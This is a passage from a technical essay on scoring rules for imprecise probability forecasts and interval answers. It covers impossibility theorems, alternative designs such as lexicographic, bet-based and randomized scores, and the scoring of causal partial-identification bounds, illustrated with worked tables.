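| 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.70 | A forecaster who believes 0.45 expects to lose 0.12 by claiming the range and 0.25 by being honest |
| 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.95 | The same forecaster expects to lose 0.22 by claiming the range |
| 0.126 | 0.286 | 0.216 | 1.00 | The range earns exactly what the report 0.465 earns |
| 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.290 | 1.14 | The report 0.45 loses only 0.303 or 0.203 |
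| 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.390 | 1.30 | The report 0.45 is better by a larger margin |

A penalty below 0.126 encourages false vagueness, while a higher one encourages overreach. At 0.126 the honest range scores the same as a single number, which is the best it can do. The evaluator could create such a tie for every range, for instance by scoring its midpoint, but then 0.3 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.45 would all earn the same score, and the forecaster would have no reason to reveal how uncertain she is.

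Scoring the two ends separately and adding the losses fails as well. The range 0.3 to 0.6 then loses 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if it rains and 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if it stays dry. Reporting 0.45 for both ends lowers these losses to 0.605 and 0.405. The Brier score penalizes the spread between the ends as if they were two inconsistent forecasts of the same event. Seidenfeld and colleagues give the extreme case of a forecaster who knows nothing and honestly reports 0 to 1. Under their version of this sum, which adds a constant, she loses 2 whatever happens but would lose only 1.5 by reporting 0.5 for both ends.

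### Two numbers to report, one line to put them on

Neither banning single-number reports nor replacing the Brier score solves this problem as long as the score is continuous, meaning that small changes in the report produce only small changes in the loss.

Suppose the range 0.3 to 0.6 changes gradually. Its lower end rises to 0.4, then its upper end rises to 0.7, then the lower end returns to 0.3, and finally the upper end returns to 0.6. The loss in rain changes without jumps along this loop and returns to where it started, so at least two different ranges on the loop must have the same loss in rain. Whichever of the two has the smaller loss in dry weather (or either, if they are equal) does at least as well as the other whatever happens. A forecaster who honestly holds the other range therefore has no strict reason to report it.

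This argument works because a range takes two numbers to state. If no report in a set does at least as well as another in both kinds of weather, the set can only form a line in the picture. A single probability fits on that line, but a lower and an upper probability that vary independently do not. The argument doesn't use expected losses or precise forecasters.

The argument needs continuity because a jump can open a gap in the curve. Suppose the evaluator adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score for a report on the wrong side of one half, and counts 0.5 itself as a forecast of rain. A forecaster with an exact probability then expects to lose at most 0.50 if she reports it honestly. The evaluator can offer a flat loss of 0.52 to anyone whose range includes values on both sides of one half. No forecaster with an exact probability would prefer this offer, but no single number guarantees a loss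 that low whether or not it rains. However, the forecaster gets the same 0.52 for 0.3 to 0.6 as for 0.1 to 0.9, so the evaluator learns only that she cannot say which outcome is more likely.

### What the published theorems assume

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities. Bruno de Finetti valued the Brier score for two properties. If a forecast is incoherent, some rival forecast has a lower loss whatever happens, and the score rewards honesty. Seidenfeld and colleagues extended the first property to certain families of ranges but found that the second does not carry over. They get around this result by dropping the requirement that the score be a single number.

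Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much more demanding definition. For them, a score is proper only if the honest report is at least as good as every other report under every probability in the forecaster's range, and strictly proper only if it is also better under at least one. The contradiction then follows almost at once. A forecaster who holds 0.3 to 0.6 must find her range at least as good as the report 0.4 when the chance of rain is 0.4. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.4 must find the report 0.4 strictly better than the range. Both are comparing the same two expected scores, so they cannot both be right. (Singh and colleagues' own proof uses the vacuous range.)

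Their theorem needs no continuity, so it also excludes scores with jumps, which the 2011 theorem does not cover. However, it provides less information about any one score. A forecaster might reasonably settle for a report that is best in the worst case, or one that no other report beats outright, but their definition does not count this as rewarding honesty.

Singh and colleagues add that a score which is merely proper must be constant across all forecasts, but there is a small exception. An evaluator could pay every forecaster the same amount but fine anyone who called rain impossible if it then rains. That score meets their definition, because someone who is certain of dry weather never expects to pay the fine and everyone else can avoid it by reporting honestly. The exception is of little use, since it affects only reports that rule out an outcome.

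Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, generalize the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues slightly and apply it to beliefs instead of paid reports. A "credence" is a degree of belief, and the score now measures how far a credence is from the truth. The conflict arises between the claim that ranges can be rational beliefs and five further assumptions:

- *Extensionality*: inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
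- *Continuity*: similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
- *Quantifiability*: a single non-negative number measures inaccuracy.
- *Admissibility*: if a belief is rational from someone's perspective, so is any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- *Strict immodesty*: a rational person finds only her own belief rational.

Admissibility and strict immodesty together serve the same purpose as strict propriety. If another belief is at least as accurate as mine whatever the truth is, admissibility makes it rational from my point of view, which strict immodesty forbids. Unlike Singh and colleagues, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do not have to say how someone whose belief is a range of probabilities would compute or compare expected scores.

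### Can accuracy ever favor an imprecise belief?

The theorem matters to philosophers because James Joyce, an influential defender of the view that closeness to the truth makes beliefs rational, also holds that vague evidence calls for imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler illustrate the second idea with an urn. You know that three of its ten balls are red and know nothing about the colors of the other seven. The chance of drawing red could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and since nothing you know favors 0.4 over 0.8, Joyce would say your belief should be no more exact than that range.

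For any range you might adopt about the urn, a continuous numerical measure of accuracy that is strictly proper for single probabilities has one of two flaws. Either some single probability matches the range's score whichever ball comes out, or someone with an exact probability expects a better score from reporting the range than from reporting honestly.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, in conversation, took the theorem as further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Miriam Schoenfield argues in *The accuracy and rationality of imprecise credences* (2017) that an epistemology centered on accuracy cannot require people to have imprecise beliefs. Her argument leaves open whether to give up the focus on accuracy or the requirement.

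Joyce would instead relax quantifiability, so that a single number no longer has to capture how accurate a range is. The case for quantifiability is weaker for ranges than it looks. Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend it by noting that degrees of belief and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) are both numbers, so the distance between them is a number too. But as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler observe, the most plausible arguments for this assumption seem to take for granted that a belief is a single number, which a defender of ranges denies. Without the assumption, however, an inquirer may be unable to say which of two beliefs is more accurate.

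Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep a restricted version of quantifiability and reject strict immodesty. Suppose Jules thinks the chance of rain is between 0.85 and 0.95, and Jim thinks it is between 0.8499 and 0.95. Under strict immodesty, each must regard the other as irrational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose a milder requirement, that a rational person should find her own belief to be among the rational ones. This resembles asking for a proper score instead of a strictly proper one. It ensures that no rival scores better than the honest range, but gives no reason to choose the honest range over rivals that tie with it.

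How much the theorem counts against imprecise belief depends on whether anything besides accuracy matters. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine two people, Bill and Carole, whose beliefs are equally accurate whatever the truth. If the evidence supports Carole's beliefs and not Bill's, it would be odd to call them equally rational. Likewise, with the urn, a single number may be at least as accurate as your range under a given measure, but that does not give you evidence for the number. A person who thinks accuracy is the only epistemic good must disregard this lack of evidence, but anyone else can accept the theorem and still think the range is the right thing to believe.

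An evaluator cares less about whether a forecaster's belief is rational than about whether she will reveal it. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, doubts that the evaluator always needs to give her an incentive to be perfectly honest. He separates two kinds of error: endorsing a bet that loses, and failing to endorse one that would have won. A forecaster who is too afraid of the first kind will report ranges that are too wide, and a score that encourages narrower ones may draw out useful information. Public health officials might instead want a score that encourages more caution than a forecaster would choose herself.

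Konek also has a practical reason to keep continuous numerical scores despite the theorem. Programmers train neural networks in small steps that reduce a numerical loss, so the loss needs to change smoothly. His argument is persuasive when the evaluator knows in which direction the forecaster misreports. Otherwise, she will find it hard to tell how much of a range reflects the evidence and how much reflects the score.

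### Why prediction intervals escape

Konek describes the intervals that research teams submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub as imprecise forecasts, and the weighted interval score as a score for them. But that score is proper, and the impossibility theorems do not apply to it, because an interval for a number usually expresses something different from a range of probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster must predict the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of heads is exactly one half on each toss, and the 95% interval for the total is about 40 to 60. The interval is wide because the tosses vary, even though her probabilities are precise. Its ends are two quantiles of a single distribution, and the interval score rewards her for reporting them.

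The loop argument also fails here because the number of heads can take many values, so two reports that tie on one outcome can each do better on another. Under the interval score with α = 0.2, the intervals 40 to 60 and 45 to 65 both lose 20 if the outcome is 50. If the outcome is 42, the first loses 20 and the second loses 50, and if it is 63, the losses are reversed. With rain, two reports that tie on one outcome can differ only on the other, so one of them always does at least as well.

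The interval score still gives no guidance to a forecaster whose belief about the number is imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe someone who finds a coin near a factory that makes two kinds of trick coin. One kind lands heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. If she forecasts the number of heads in 100 tosses, the upper end of her 95% interval should be about 34 for the first kind and about 83 for the second, and she may have no idea how many of each kind the factory makes.

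## Which designs can reward a range of probabilities after all?

The impossibility theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues applies to scores that are continuous, consist of a single number, and depend only on the report and the weather. Each design below drops one of these conditions or meets a weaker standard than strict propriety. Most also specify how a forecaster whose belief is a range chooses between reports, which matters at least as much as the formula.

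### Two scores in order of priority

Konek reports that Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed replacing the single-number score with a lexicographic score that is strictly proper for the lower and upper probabilities of one event. A lexicographic score has two parts, and the second matters only when reports tie on the first, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when words share the same first letter.

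A simple rule of this kind uses two Brier scores, each with a fixed surcharge of 1 in one kind of weather:

| | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| First part (upper end *u*) | 1 + (1 − *u*)² | *u*² |
| Second part (lower end *l*) | (1 − *l*)² | 1 + *l*² |

Suppose a forecaster's range is 0.3 to 0.6, and she judges each report by its highest expected loss over that range. In the first part, the surcharge makes the loss larger if it rains, so her worst case is a 0.6 chance of rain. Her report does not affect the surcharge, so she minimizes the rest of the loss by setting *u* to 0.6. In the second part, the loss is larger if it stays dry, so her worst case is a 0.3 chance of rain, and she sets *l* to 0.3. Reporting 0.3 to 0.6 therefore gives her a lower worst-case expected loss than any other report.

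This works only if the two parts stay separate. Adding them together gives the score that failed in the previous section, where reporting 0.45 for both ends scored better than reporting the honest range, whatever the weather.

Keeping the parts of the score separate makes the rule hard to use. Over a season of forecasts, two forecasters will almost never tie on the first part, so the lower ends of their ranges will hardly ever affect their ranking. The evaluator also can't turn the score into a cash payment, because that would combine the parts into one number. The rule also depends on forecasters thinking in worst cases. Someone who privately settles on 0.45 will report 0.45 for both ends.

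### Listing every acceptable number

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary score for single numbers and look at all the numbers a forecaster would find acceptable to report under it. Which numbers those are depends on her decision rule. Take the factory's trick coin again, which lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Under the Brier score, the three rules they compare give these results:

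| Decision rule | A number is acceptable if | Acceptable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | it is the best report under at least one probability she considers possible | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Maximality | no other number is better under all of them | everything from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Worst case | its highest expected loss is the lowest available | 0.5 |

E-admissibility, which Schervish and colleagues credit to Levi, recovers her belief exactly, including the gap in the middle, because a strictly proper score makes each probability its own unique best report. Maximality fills in the gap, because any number below 0.5 is worse than 0.5 if the true chance is 0.75, and any number above 0.5 is worse if the true chance is 0.25.

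The worst-case rule reveals much less. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who follows it reports 0.5 if her range includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of her range nearest to 0.5. Under another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues examine, the forecaster with the trick coin would report about 0.58 instead. Each of the first two rules gives the same result under every strictly proper score.

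Schervish and colleagues extend the approach to sets of complete distributions by adding the scores for a long sequence of events, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. This method would suit a forecaster who is considering two possible distributions for the number of heads in 100 tosses.

This approach avoids the impossibility theorem because it scores one number at a time, not the whole range. But it doesn't reward the forecaster for giving a complete list. If her range is 0.3 to 0.6 and she names only 0.45, that number is acceptable, and the score gives her no reason to add the others.

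### Scoring the bets a forecaster would accept

A range of probabilities can also describe how someone bets. A forecaster whose range for rain is 0.3 to 0.6 would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and would sell one for 60 cents or more. She would do neither at prices in between.

An evaluator could find out the forecaster's range by having someone trade with her at the prices she names. But Schervish and colleagues point out that if the other trader already knows whether it will rain, the forecaster can be sure of avoiding a loss only by offering to buy at $0 and sell at $1, which is the vacuous answer.

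Konek scores the bets without anyone trading. Once the weather is known, every possible bet is either a winner or a loser. He penalizes both accepting losing bets and missing winning ones, and each penalty grows with the amount of money involved. A narrow range means accepting more bets, which risks a larger penalty for losing ones, while a wide range risks a larger penalty for missed winners.

In one example with three possible outcomes, Konek penalizes losses more heavily than missed gains. Rain gives a simpler example of the same idea. Suppose a dollar lost counts *k* times as much as a dollar of missed gains, and there are $1 tickets on rain at every price from 0 to 1.

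If it rains, buying a ticket at price *c* would have gained 1 − *c*. The forecaster refused to buy at prices above *l*, and the gains she missed add up to (1 − *l*)²/2. She agreed to sell at prices of *u* or more, and her losses on those sales add up to (1 − *u*)²/2, which count *k* times. The calculation for dry weather is similar. After doubling everything to remove the fractions, her penalty is

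(1 − *l*)² + *k*(1 − *u*)² if it rains, and *k* *l*² + *u*² if it stays dry.

| Report | *k* = 1: rain | *k* = 1: dry | *k* = 1.87: rain | *k* = 1.87: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | **0.605** | **0.405** | 0.868 | 0.581 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.410 | 0.828 | 0.549 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.450 | **0.789** | **0.528** |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.730 | 0.530 | 0.808 | 0.565 |

When *k* is 1, the score is again the sum of two Brier scores, and the single number scores better than a range. When *k* is 1.87, the range 0.3 to 0.6 has the table's lowest penalty in both kinds of weather. It is also admissible, meaning no other report does at least as well in one kind of weather and better in the other.

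Suppose someone believes that the chance of rain is exactly *q*, so the odds of rain are *q*/(1 − *q*). She minimizes her expected penalty by dividing these odds by *k* to get her lower end and multiplying them by *k* to get her upper end. With *k* = 1.87 and *q* = 0.445, these ends convert to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Since that range is the unique best report for someone with this belief, no other report can do at least as well both when it rains and when it doesn't.

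The calculation also shows that weighting losses more heavily makes some imprecise reports worthwhile, but not honest reports in general. The evaluator's choice of *k* fixes the width of the best report, so someone who is certain that the chance is 0.445 does best to report a range of 0.3 to 0.6. So does someone whose honest range is 0.4 to 0.5, because the wider range has a lower penalty whatever the weather turns out to be.

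Singh and colleagues note that Konek had earlier built a family of scores on the Hurwicz criterion, a decision rule that weighs the best case against the worst. A simple score based on the same idea takes a weighted average of the Brier losses at the two ends of the range. If the end closer to the truth gets *k* times the weight of the other, this score equals the formula above up to a constant factor, so it has the same limitation.

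Konek's larger goal is to find, for every coherent belief, a score that makes that belief admissible and no incoherent belief admissible. Roughly, a person with coherent beliefs accepts every bet that cannot lose and refuses every bet that is sure to lose. They also accept the combination of any two bets they accept, and the same bets at higher stakes.

For three outcomes, he gives a method that he calls "lamentably baroque". He starts with a chosen set of probabilities, designs the penalties around it, and shows that the set is then admissible. He does not prove that the penalties exclude every incoherent belief. That depends on two conjectures, roughly that a borderline bet remains borderline at other stakes, and that a mixture of two borderline bets is still acceptable. Extending the method to more than three outcomes is also unfinished.

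### Announcing how the range will be used

Singh and colleagues start from the fact that people usually use forecasts to make decisions. A decision-maker who receives the range 0.3 to 0.6 must turn it into an action, for instance by averaging over the range or preparing for the worst case. Singh and colleagues propose that she announce her method in advance and pay the forecaster a share of her payoff, possibly with a fixed fee. The forecaster can then use the same method to compare reports that he could not otherwise rank.

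They describe a score by Fröhlich and Williamson as the worst-case version of this idea. Suppose the decision-maker must choose a number and receives the Brier loss for it. If the forecaster reports 0.3 to 0.6, the decision-maker chooses 0.5, which gives her a loss of 0.25 whether or not it rains. Her expected loss would be higher with a lower number if the chance of rain were 0.6, and with a higher number if the chance were 0.3.

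A forecaster who also judges by the worst case cannot gain by lying, because 0.5 is the number she would have chosen herself. The score is therefore proper, but not strictly proper, because she would get the same result by reporting 0.1 to 0.9, or simply 0.5.

Singh and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with a wide class of methods. Sharing the payoff is proper for any method the decision-maker announces, but it is not strictly proper if the method respects unanimity. A method respects unanimity if it ranks one action at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good under every probability in the range. Averaging, the worst case and the Hurwicz criterion all do. For example, if the decision-maker announces that she will use the midpoint, a forecaster can report 0.3 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.45 with the same result.

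### Drawing the weight after the report

The solution Singh and colleagues propose is to announce only a probability distribution over methods and to draw one after the forecaster has reported. For rain, the procedure can work like this:

1. The decision-maker announces that she will draw a weight λ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. The forecaster reports *l* and *u*.
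3. The decision-maker draws λ and computes the single probability λ*l* + (1 − λ)*u*.
4. Once the weather is known, the forecaster receives the Brier loss of that probability.

Let *L* and *U* be the true ends of the forecaster's range, and suppose she collapses her own range with the same weight. For a given λ, she then treats the chance of rain as λ*L* + (1 − λ)*U*. As with any Brier score, her expected loss is a part she can't influence plus the squared difference between this number and the one the decision-maker scores. Averaged over all values of λ, the squared difference is

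(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)/3, where *a* = *l* − *L* and *b* = *u* − *U*.

This is zero only if both *a* and *b* are zero, so her unique best report is her true range. If that range is 0.3 to 0.6, she expects to lose 0.2400 by reporting it and 0.2475 by reporting 0.45 for both ends.

The randomness matters because a forecaster who knew λ in advance would only need to get one number right. Singh and colleagues compare this to voting. Each probability in the range is like a voter, and a fixed weight makes one of them a dictator who decides everything. A forecaster who knows the dictator can report that probability and leave out the rest, but not if the decision-maker chooses the dictator after she reports. Singh and colleagues' general result assumes that every weighting is possible. For a range with two ends, any two different weights are enough, so the decision-maker could toss a coin and score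 the lower end on heads and the upper end on tails.

The decision-maker's best action must also differ for every probability. This is true if she chooses a number and is scored by Brier loss, but not if she only decides whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries one only when the chance of rain is above 0.7, the reports 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.2 both lead her to leave it at home, whatever the weight.

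### Will the forecaster go along with the draw?

The proof assumes that the forecaster's probability of rain depends on which weight the decision-maker draws. In the coin-toss version, she must treat the chance of rain as 0.3 after heads and 0.6 after tails, although the coin has nothing to do with the weather.

Now consider a forecaster who privately collapses her range to 0.45 and keeps that number whatever the draw. Her expected loss is

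0.2475 + (*m* − 0.45)² + *w*²/12,

where *m* is the midpoint of her report and *w* is its width. She does best with a width of zero and a midpoint of 0.45, so she reports 0.45 twice.

| Report | Expected loss if she follows the draw | Expected loss if she settles on 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | **0.2475** |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2433 | 0.2483 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | **0.2400** | 0.2550 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2433 | 0.2683 |
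| 0 to 1 | 0.2833 | 0.3333 |

The problem also affects forecasters whose belief remains a range. Averaged over the draw, the honest range loses 0.3100 if it rains and 0.2100 if it stays dry, while reporting 0.45 twice loses only 0.3025 or 0.2025. A forecaster who treats the draw as unrelated to the weather and averages over it should therefore prefer 0.45, even if she judges by the worst case. The average is an ordinary continuous score, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. The randomized rule avoids this result only for forecasters who connect their belief about rain to the draw.

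The rule discourages all forecasters from overstating their ranges. A forecaster with an exact probability loses *w*²/12 on average by claiming a range of width *w* around it, and a forecaster who follows the draw loses by exaggerating her range. But the rule rewards reporting an honest range only for forecasters who follow the announced procedure. An evaluator who receives the report 0.3 to 0.6 has some reason to believe the forecaster is that uncertain. If the report is 0.45, the evaluator can't tell whether the forecaster has an exact belief or has reduced a range to a single number herself.

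Singh and colleagues defend the procedure by arguing that forecasters cannot resolve their indecision alone without discarding the uncertainty they are supposed to report, so the decision-maker must tell them how she will handle it. This is a good reason for her to announce her method, but it does not show that a forecaster will adopt that method when judging their own pay.

The assumption is more natural if the range comes from a group, an interpretation that Singh and colleagues also suggest. Suppose the operator of one weather station puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the operator of another puts it at 0.6. If a coin toss determines whose number counts and who is paid, each operator does best to submit her honest number, and neither has to change her mind after the toss. But each operator then faces an ordinary Brier score for an exact probability, and the range describes their disagreement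 instead of one person's uncertainty.

Singh and colleagues tested their rule only in a computer simulation of a forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.6. With a known weight of one half, reporting 0.5 as both ends of the range scored as well as reporting the honest range. Under the worst-case method, several other ranges also scored as well as the honest one. With a random weight, only the honest range had the best expected score. The simulated forecaster was built to follow the announced procedure, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether a person or a language model would follow it.

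## How should an answer be scored when the target is the set of values the evidence leaves open?

The evaluator in the drug trial will never see what share of patients would recover only with the drug. But if she can work out the identified set from the recovery rates of 70% and 40%, she can compare the report with that set directly.

### Where 0.3 to 0.6 comes from

Let *a* be the share of patients who would recover either way, *b* the share who would recover only if treated, *c* the share who would recover only if untreated, and *d* the share who would never recover. The recovery rate is *a* + *b* = 0.7 with the drug and *a* + *c* = 0.4 without it. The same *a* appears in both equations because random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of types, apart from sampling error.

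The four shares also add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one share remains free. In terms of *a*,

*b* = 0.7 − *a*, *c* = 0.4 − *a*, *d* = *a* − 0.1.

No share can be negative, so *a* must lie between 0.1 and 0.4, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.6. Each of these populations would produce exactly the trial's results:

| Population | Either way (*a*) | Only if treated (*b*) | Only if untreated (*c*) | Never (*d*) |
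|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest patients helped | 0.40 | **0.30** | 0 | 0.30 |
| An intermediate case | 0.25 | **0.45** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Most patients helped | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0 |

Subtracting one recovery rate from the other gives *b* − *c* = 0.3. The trial therefore shows the drug's average effect, which is how many more patients it helps than harms, but not how many it helps. In Maringgele's example, an educational program with an average effect of zero may have done nothing, or it may have helped some students and harmed equally many.

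If the recovery rate is *p*₁ with the drug and *p*₀ without it, the same steps show that *b* is at least *p*₁ − *p*₀ (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₀. The width of this range is the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₀, 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₀. If 98% of treated patients recovered, the range could be no wider than 0.02, so a question of this kind can have a narrow answer.

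The economist Charles Manski derived worst-case bounds on average treatment effects in 1990, and Tian and Pearl followed in 2000 with bounds on the share of patients helped. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) gives a general definition of the best possible bound on a quantity, which runs from its lowest to its highest value among all causal models that reproduce the observed data. For larger problems, a computer search such as linear programming replaces the algebra.

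The identified set therefore depends on both the data and the assumptions. Suppose that patients had chosen for themselves whether to take the drug, that half did, and that the two recovery rates were the same as before. The drug might have made the difference only for treated patients who recovered (35% of the total) and untreated patients who did not (30%), so the identified set would be 0 to 0.65. Random assignment raises the lower end to 0.3.

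### Charging for omission and surplus

An evaluator who knows the identified set can apply one penalty for each unit of the set that the reported interval leaves out, and another for each unit of the interval that lies outside the set. For any positive penalties, the exact set is the unique best answer, because it incurs neither penalty and every other interval incurs at least one.

| Report | Left out | Surplus | Loss if both charges are 1 | Loss if omission costs 5 and surplus 1 |
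|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| 0.315 to 0.585 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The point 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The charges affect only the ranking of wrong answers. The point 0.45 beats the vacuous answer when the omission and surplus charges are equal, but does worse when the omission charge is five times the surplus charge. A user who would act on a false claim of precision has good reason to set the omission charge high.

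The impossibility theorems for ranges of probabilities do not apply here, because the evaluator knows the correct range and can check both ends of the answer against it.

The formula cannot penalize a wrong point answer when the identified set is also a single point, because points have no length. If the set is the point 0.3, the answer 0.5 leaves out no length and adds none, so its loss is 0. Basing the charges on the distance between corresponding endpoints fixes this. The omission charge applies to each unit by which a reported endpoint cuts into the set, and the surplus charge applies to each unit by which it overshoots. Losses are unchanged for reports that overlap the set, but the answer 0.5 is now penalized for being 0.2 too high at both ends.

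All of this requires an evaluator who can compute the set. If the evaluator can only confirm that a bound is valid, the scoring rule needs a different design.

### Scoring against a simulated truth

Researchers who compare bounding methods often create artificial populations, in which they know every patient's type and can compute the true share. They can then apply the interval score to that share, but this rewards a different answer from the set of values the evidence leaves open.

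At α = 0.1, an answerer who thinks every share from 0.3 to 0.6 is equally likely minimizes her expected loss by reporting 0.315 to 0.585. Her expected loss is 0.285, slightly less than the 0.300 she would expect from reporting the identified set.

A different belief leads to a different report. Someone who thinks harm is rare might use a probability density that is highest at 0.3 and falls steadily to zero at 0.6. Her best report is 0.308 to 0.533. Someone who is sure that a patient's outcome with the drug is unrelated to the outcome without it would report the single value 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. All three beliefs fit the trial equally well, so the reports differ only because of what each person already believed.

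The evaluator's simulation has the same effect. If the drug never harms anyone in her artificial populations, the true share is always 0.3, and an answerer who always reports that point gets a perfect score. Maringgele notes that most papers on bounding methods generate test cases by sampling directly from the probability distributions compatible with a method, whereas he simulates causal mechanisms. He leaves open which is more realistic. Under the interval score, the choice of how to generate test cases partly determines which method scores best.

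Lowering α reduces the problem. As α approaches zero, the best report widens to include everything the answerer considers possible. This report matches the identified set only if she rules out nothing the evidence allows.

### How guaranteed bounds fare in practice

Two studies from 2026 show how heavily the interval score can penalize a bound that never misses. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, estimated the average of a quantity in one population from measurements made in another. The quantity always lay between 0 and 1, and neighboring measurements resembled each other, so they contained less information than their number suggested. In 300 simulated trials with α = 0.05, the results included these:

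| Interval | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically guaranteed bound | 100% | 10.438 | 10.438 |
| Approximate interval that allows for the resemblance | 100% | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Approximate interval that ignores it | 91.7% | 0.125 | 0.134 |

The guaranteed bound's poor score was justified. The bound was more than ten times as wide as the range of possible values, so the vacuous answer, 0 to 1, would have scored much better, at 1. The ranking of the two approximate intervals is harder to justify. The interval with too little coverage scored better, although Zaytsev and colleagues excluded it when they chose the best method.

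*Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (Verbii, 2026) tested a worst-case method on five standard datasets, including housing prices and the strength of concrete. The method first finds the lowest and highest predictions that fit the data under assumed limits on noise and on how complicated the underlying pattern can be. This range resembles an identified set. The method then widens the interval using held-out data. The paper compared it with a form of conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from past errors.

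When the test cases resembled the training data, the worst-case intervals covered nearly every outcome but were more than twice as wide as the conformal intervals at the median. They had a worse interval score in 18 of 19 comparisons. When the test cases differed from the training data, the worst-case intervals covered 99.7% of outcomes, against 89.0% for the conformal intervals, but still scored worse in 16 of 18 comparisons. In 12 of the 18, they scored worse than even a constant interval that ignored all information about the individual case. The main exception was a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls, where the worst-case intervals scored better on shifted data, averaging 2.73 against 3.24 for the conformal intervals.

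Both studies had a number to check answers against, so neither involved a quantity that the evidence can only bound. The interval score's result is reasonable when the task is to predict a number that can be checked. But the score gives no credit for guaranteeing that an interval contains the true value, so it is unsuitable if the evaluator wants to know every value the evidence leaves open.

### How researchers judge bounding methods

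Maringgele compared methods on simulated datasets. For each dataset, he chose the method with the narrowest interval among those that contained the true value or missed it by less than 1% of the possible range. When the target was the average effect of a treatment and a hidden factor was at work, the ordinary 95% confidence interval from a regression that ignores this factor was chosen in 1,709 of 2,000 datasets.

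The sharp bounds for this problem always span half of the possible range (−1 to 1), because each patient has one unseen outcome, either 0 or 1, and together these can move the average effect by 1. A method whose intervals average half the range has therefore done as well as the evidence allows, but Maringgele's rule gives a better score to any narrower interval that happens to contain the truth.

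For the share of patients helped, a method that Zaffalon and colleagues published in 2021 won most often, in 1,194 of 2,000 comparisons. It fits 30 causal models to the data from random starting points and reports the range of their answers. Its intervals took up 48% of the possible range on average, compared with 52% for the sharp bounds. An interval narrower than the sharp bounds must leave out values that the data allow, so the method would have lost to the sharp bounds if the score had penalized those omissions. It won because the true share was seldom among the values it left out.

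Bellot and Dhir train a neural network on simulated causal models to produce bounds for many problems. Given a dataset, the network returns a probability distribution over the quantity of interest. They acknowledge that the shape of this distribution may depend on the mix of models used in training, but they prove that with enough data, the interval containing 100% of the probability converges to the identified set.

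An ordinary 95% interval for the share would not be a suitable answer, because it cuts off probability that lies inside the identified set. Bellot and Dhir also state a theorem that a 95% credible set contains the whole identified set in 95% of large samples. This cannot be true of an ordinary interval, but it could hold for a credible set designed to contain both endpoints of the identified set.

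They test the network on problems with two yes-or-no variables and report coverage and mean width over 100 runs. With 10 observations, the network had 99% coverage and a mean width of 0.70, while an existing sampling method had 100% and 0.92. With 400 observations, both had 100% coverage and a mean width of 0.63, but the network took 25 milliseconds and the older method 1.5 seconds. These averages do not separate the width that the evidence makes unavoidable from the surplus. Exact formulas exist for these problems, so omission and surplus could have been measured directly.

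### Scoring the recovery rates instead

The evaluator can also score the two recovery rates instead of the bounds. She asks the answerer for both rates before the trial, scores them against the patients' actual outcomes, and computes the bounds herself. The Brier score is strictly proper for each rate, so an answerer who expects 70% and 40% gets the best expected score by reporting those numbers, and the formula then gives bounds of 0.3 and 0.6.

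Under this design, the answerer cannot change the width directly and would have to misstate a rate to make the range look narrower. Reporting 90% instead of 70% for treated patients would narrow the range to 0.5 to 0.6, but it would raise her expected loss per treated patient from 0.21 to 0.25.

It works less well if she is unsure of the rates. Say she knows that 40% recover without the drug but thinks the recovery rate with it is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Her best report is 70%, which again gives 0.3 to 0.6. If the rate turns out to be 60%, the identified set is 0.2 to 0.6, and the computed interval leaves out a quarter of it.

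The evaluator can then ask the forecaster about the endpoints of the range. The lower endpoint is the difference between the recovery rates, and the upper one is the proportion of untreated patients who do not recover. She will learn both from the trial, although the share of patients helped will remain unobservable. She can therefore ask for a low quantile of the lower endpoint and a high quantile of the upper one, and score each with the pinball loss.

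### Precision that comes from assumptions

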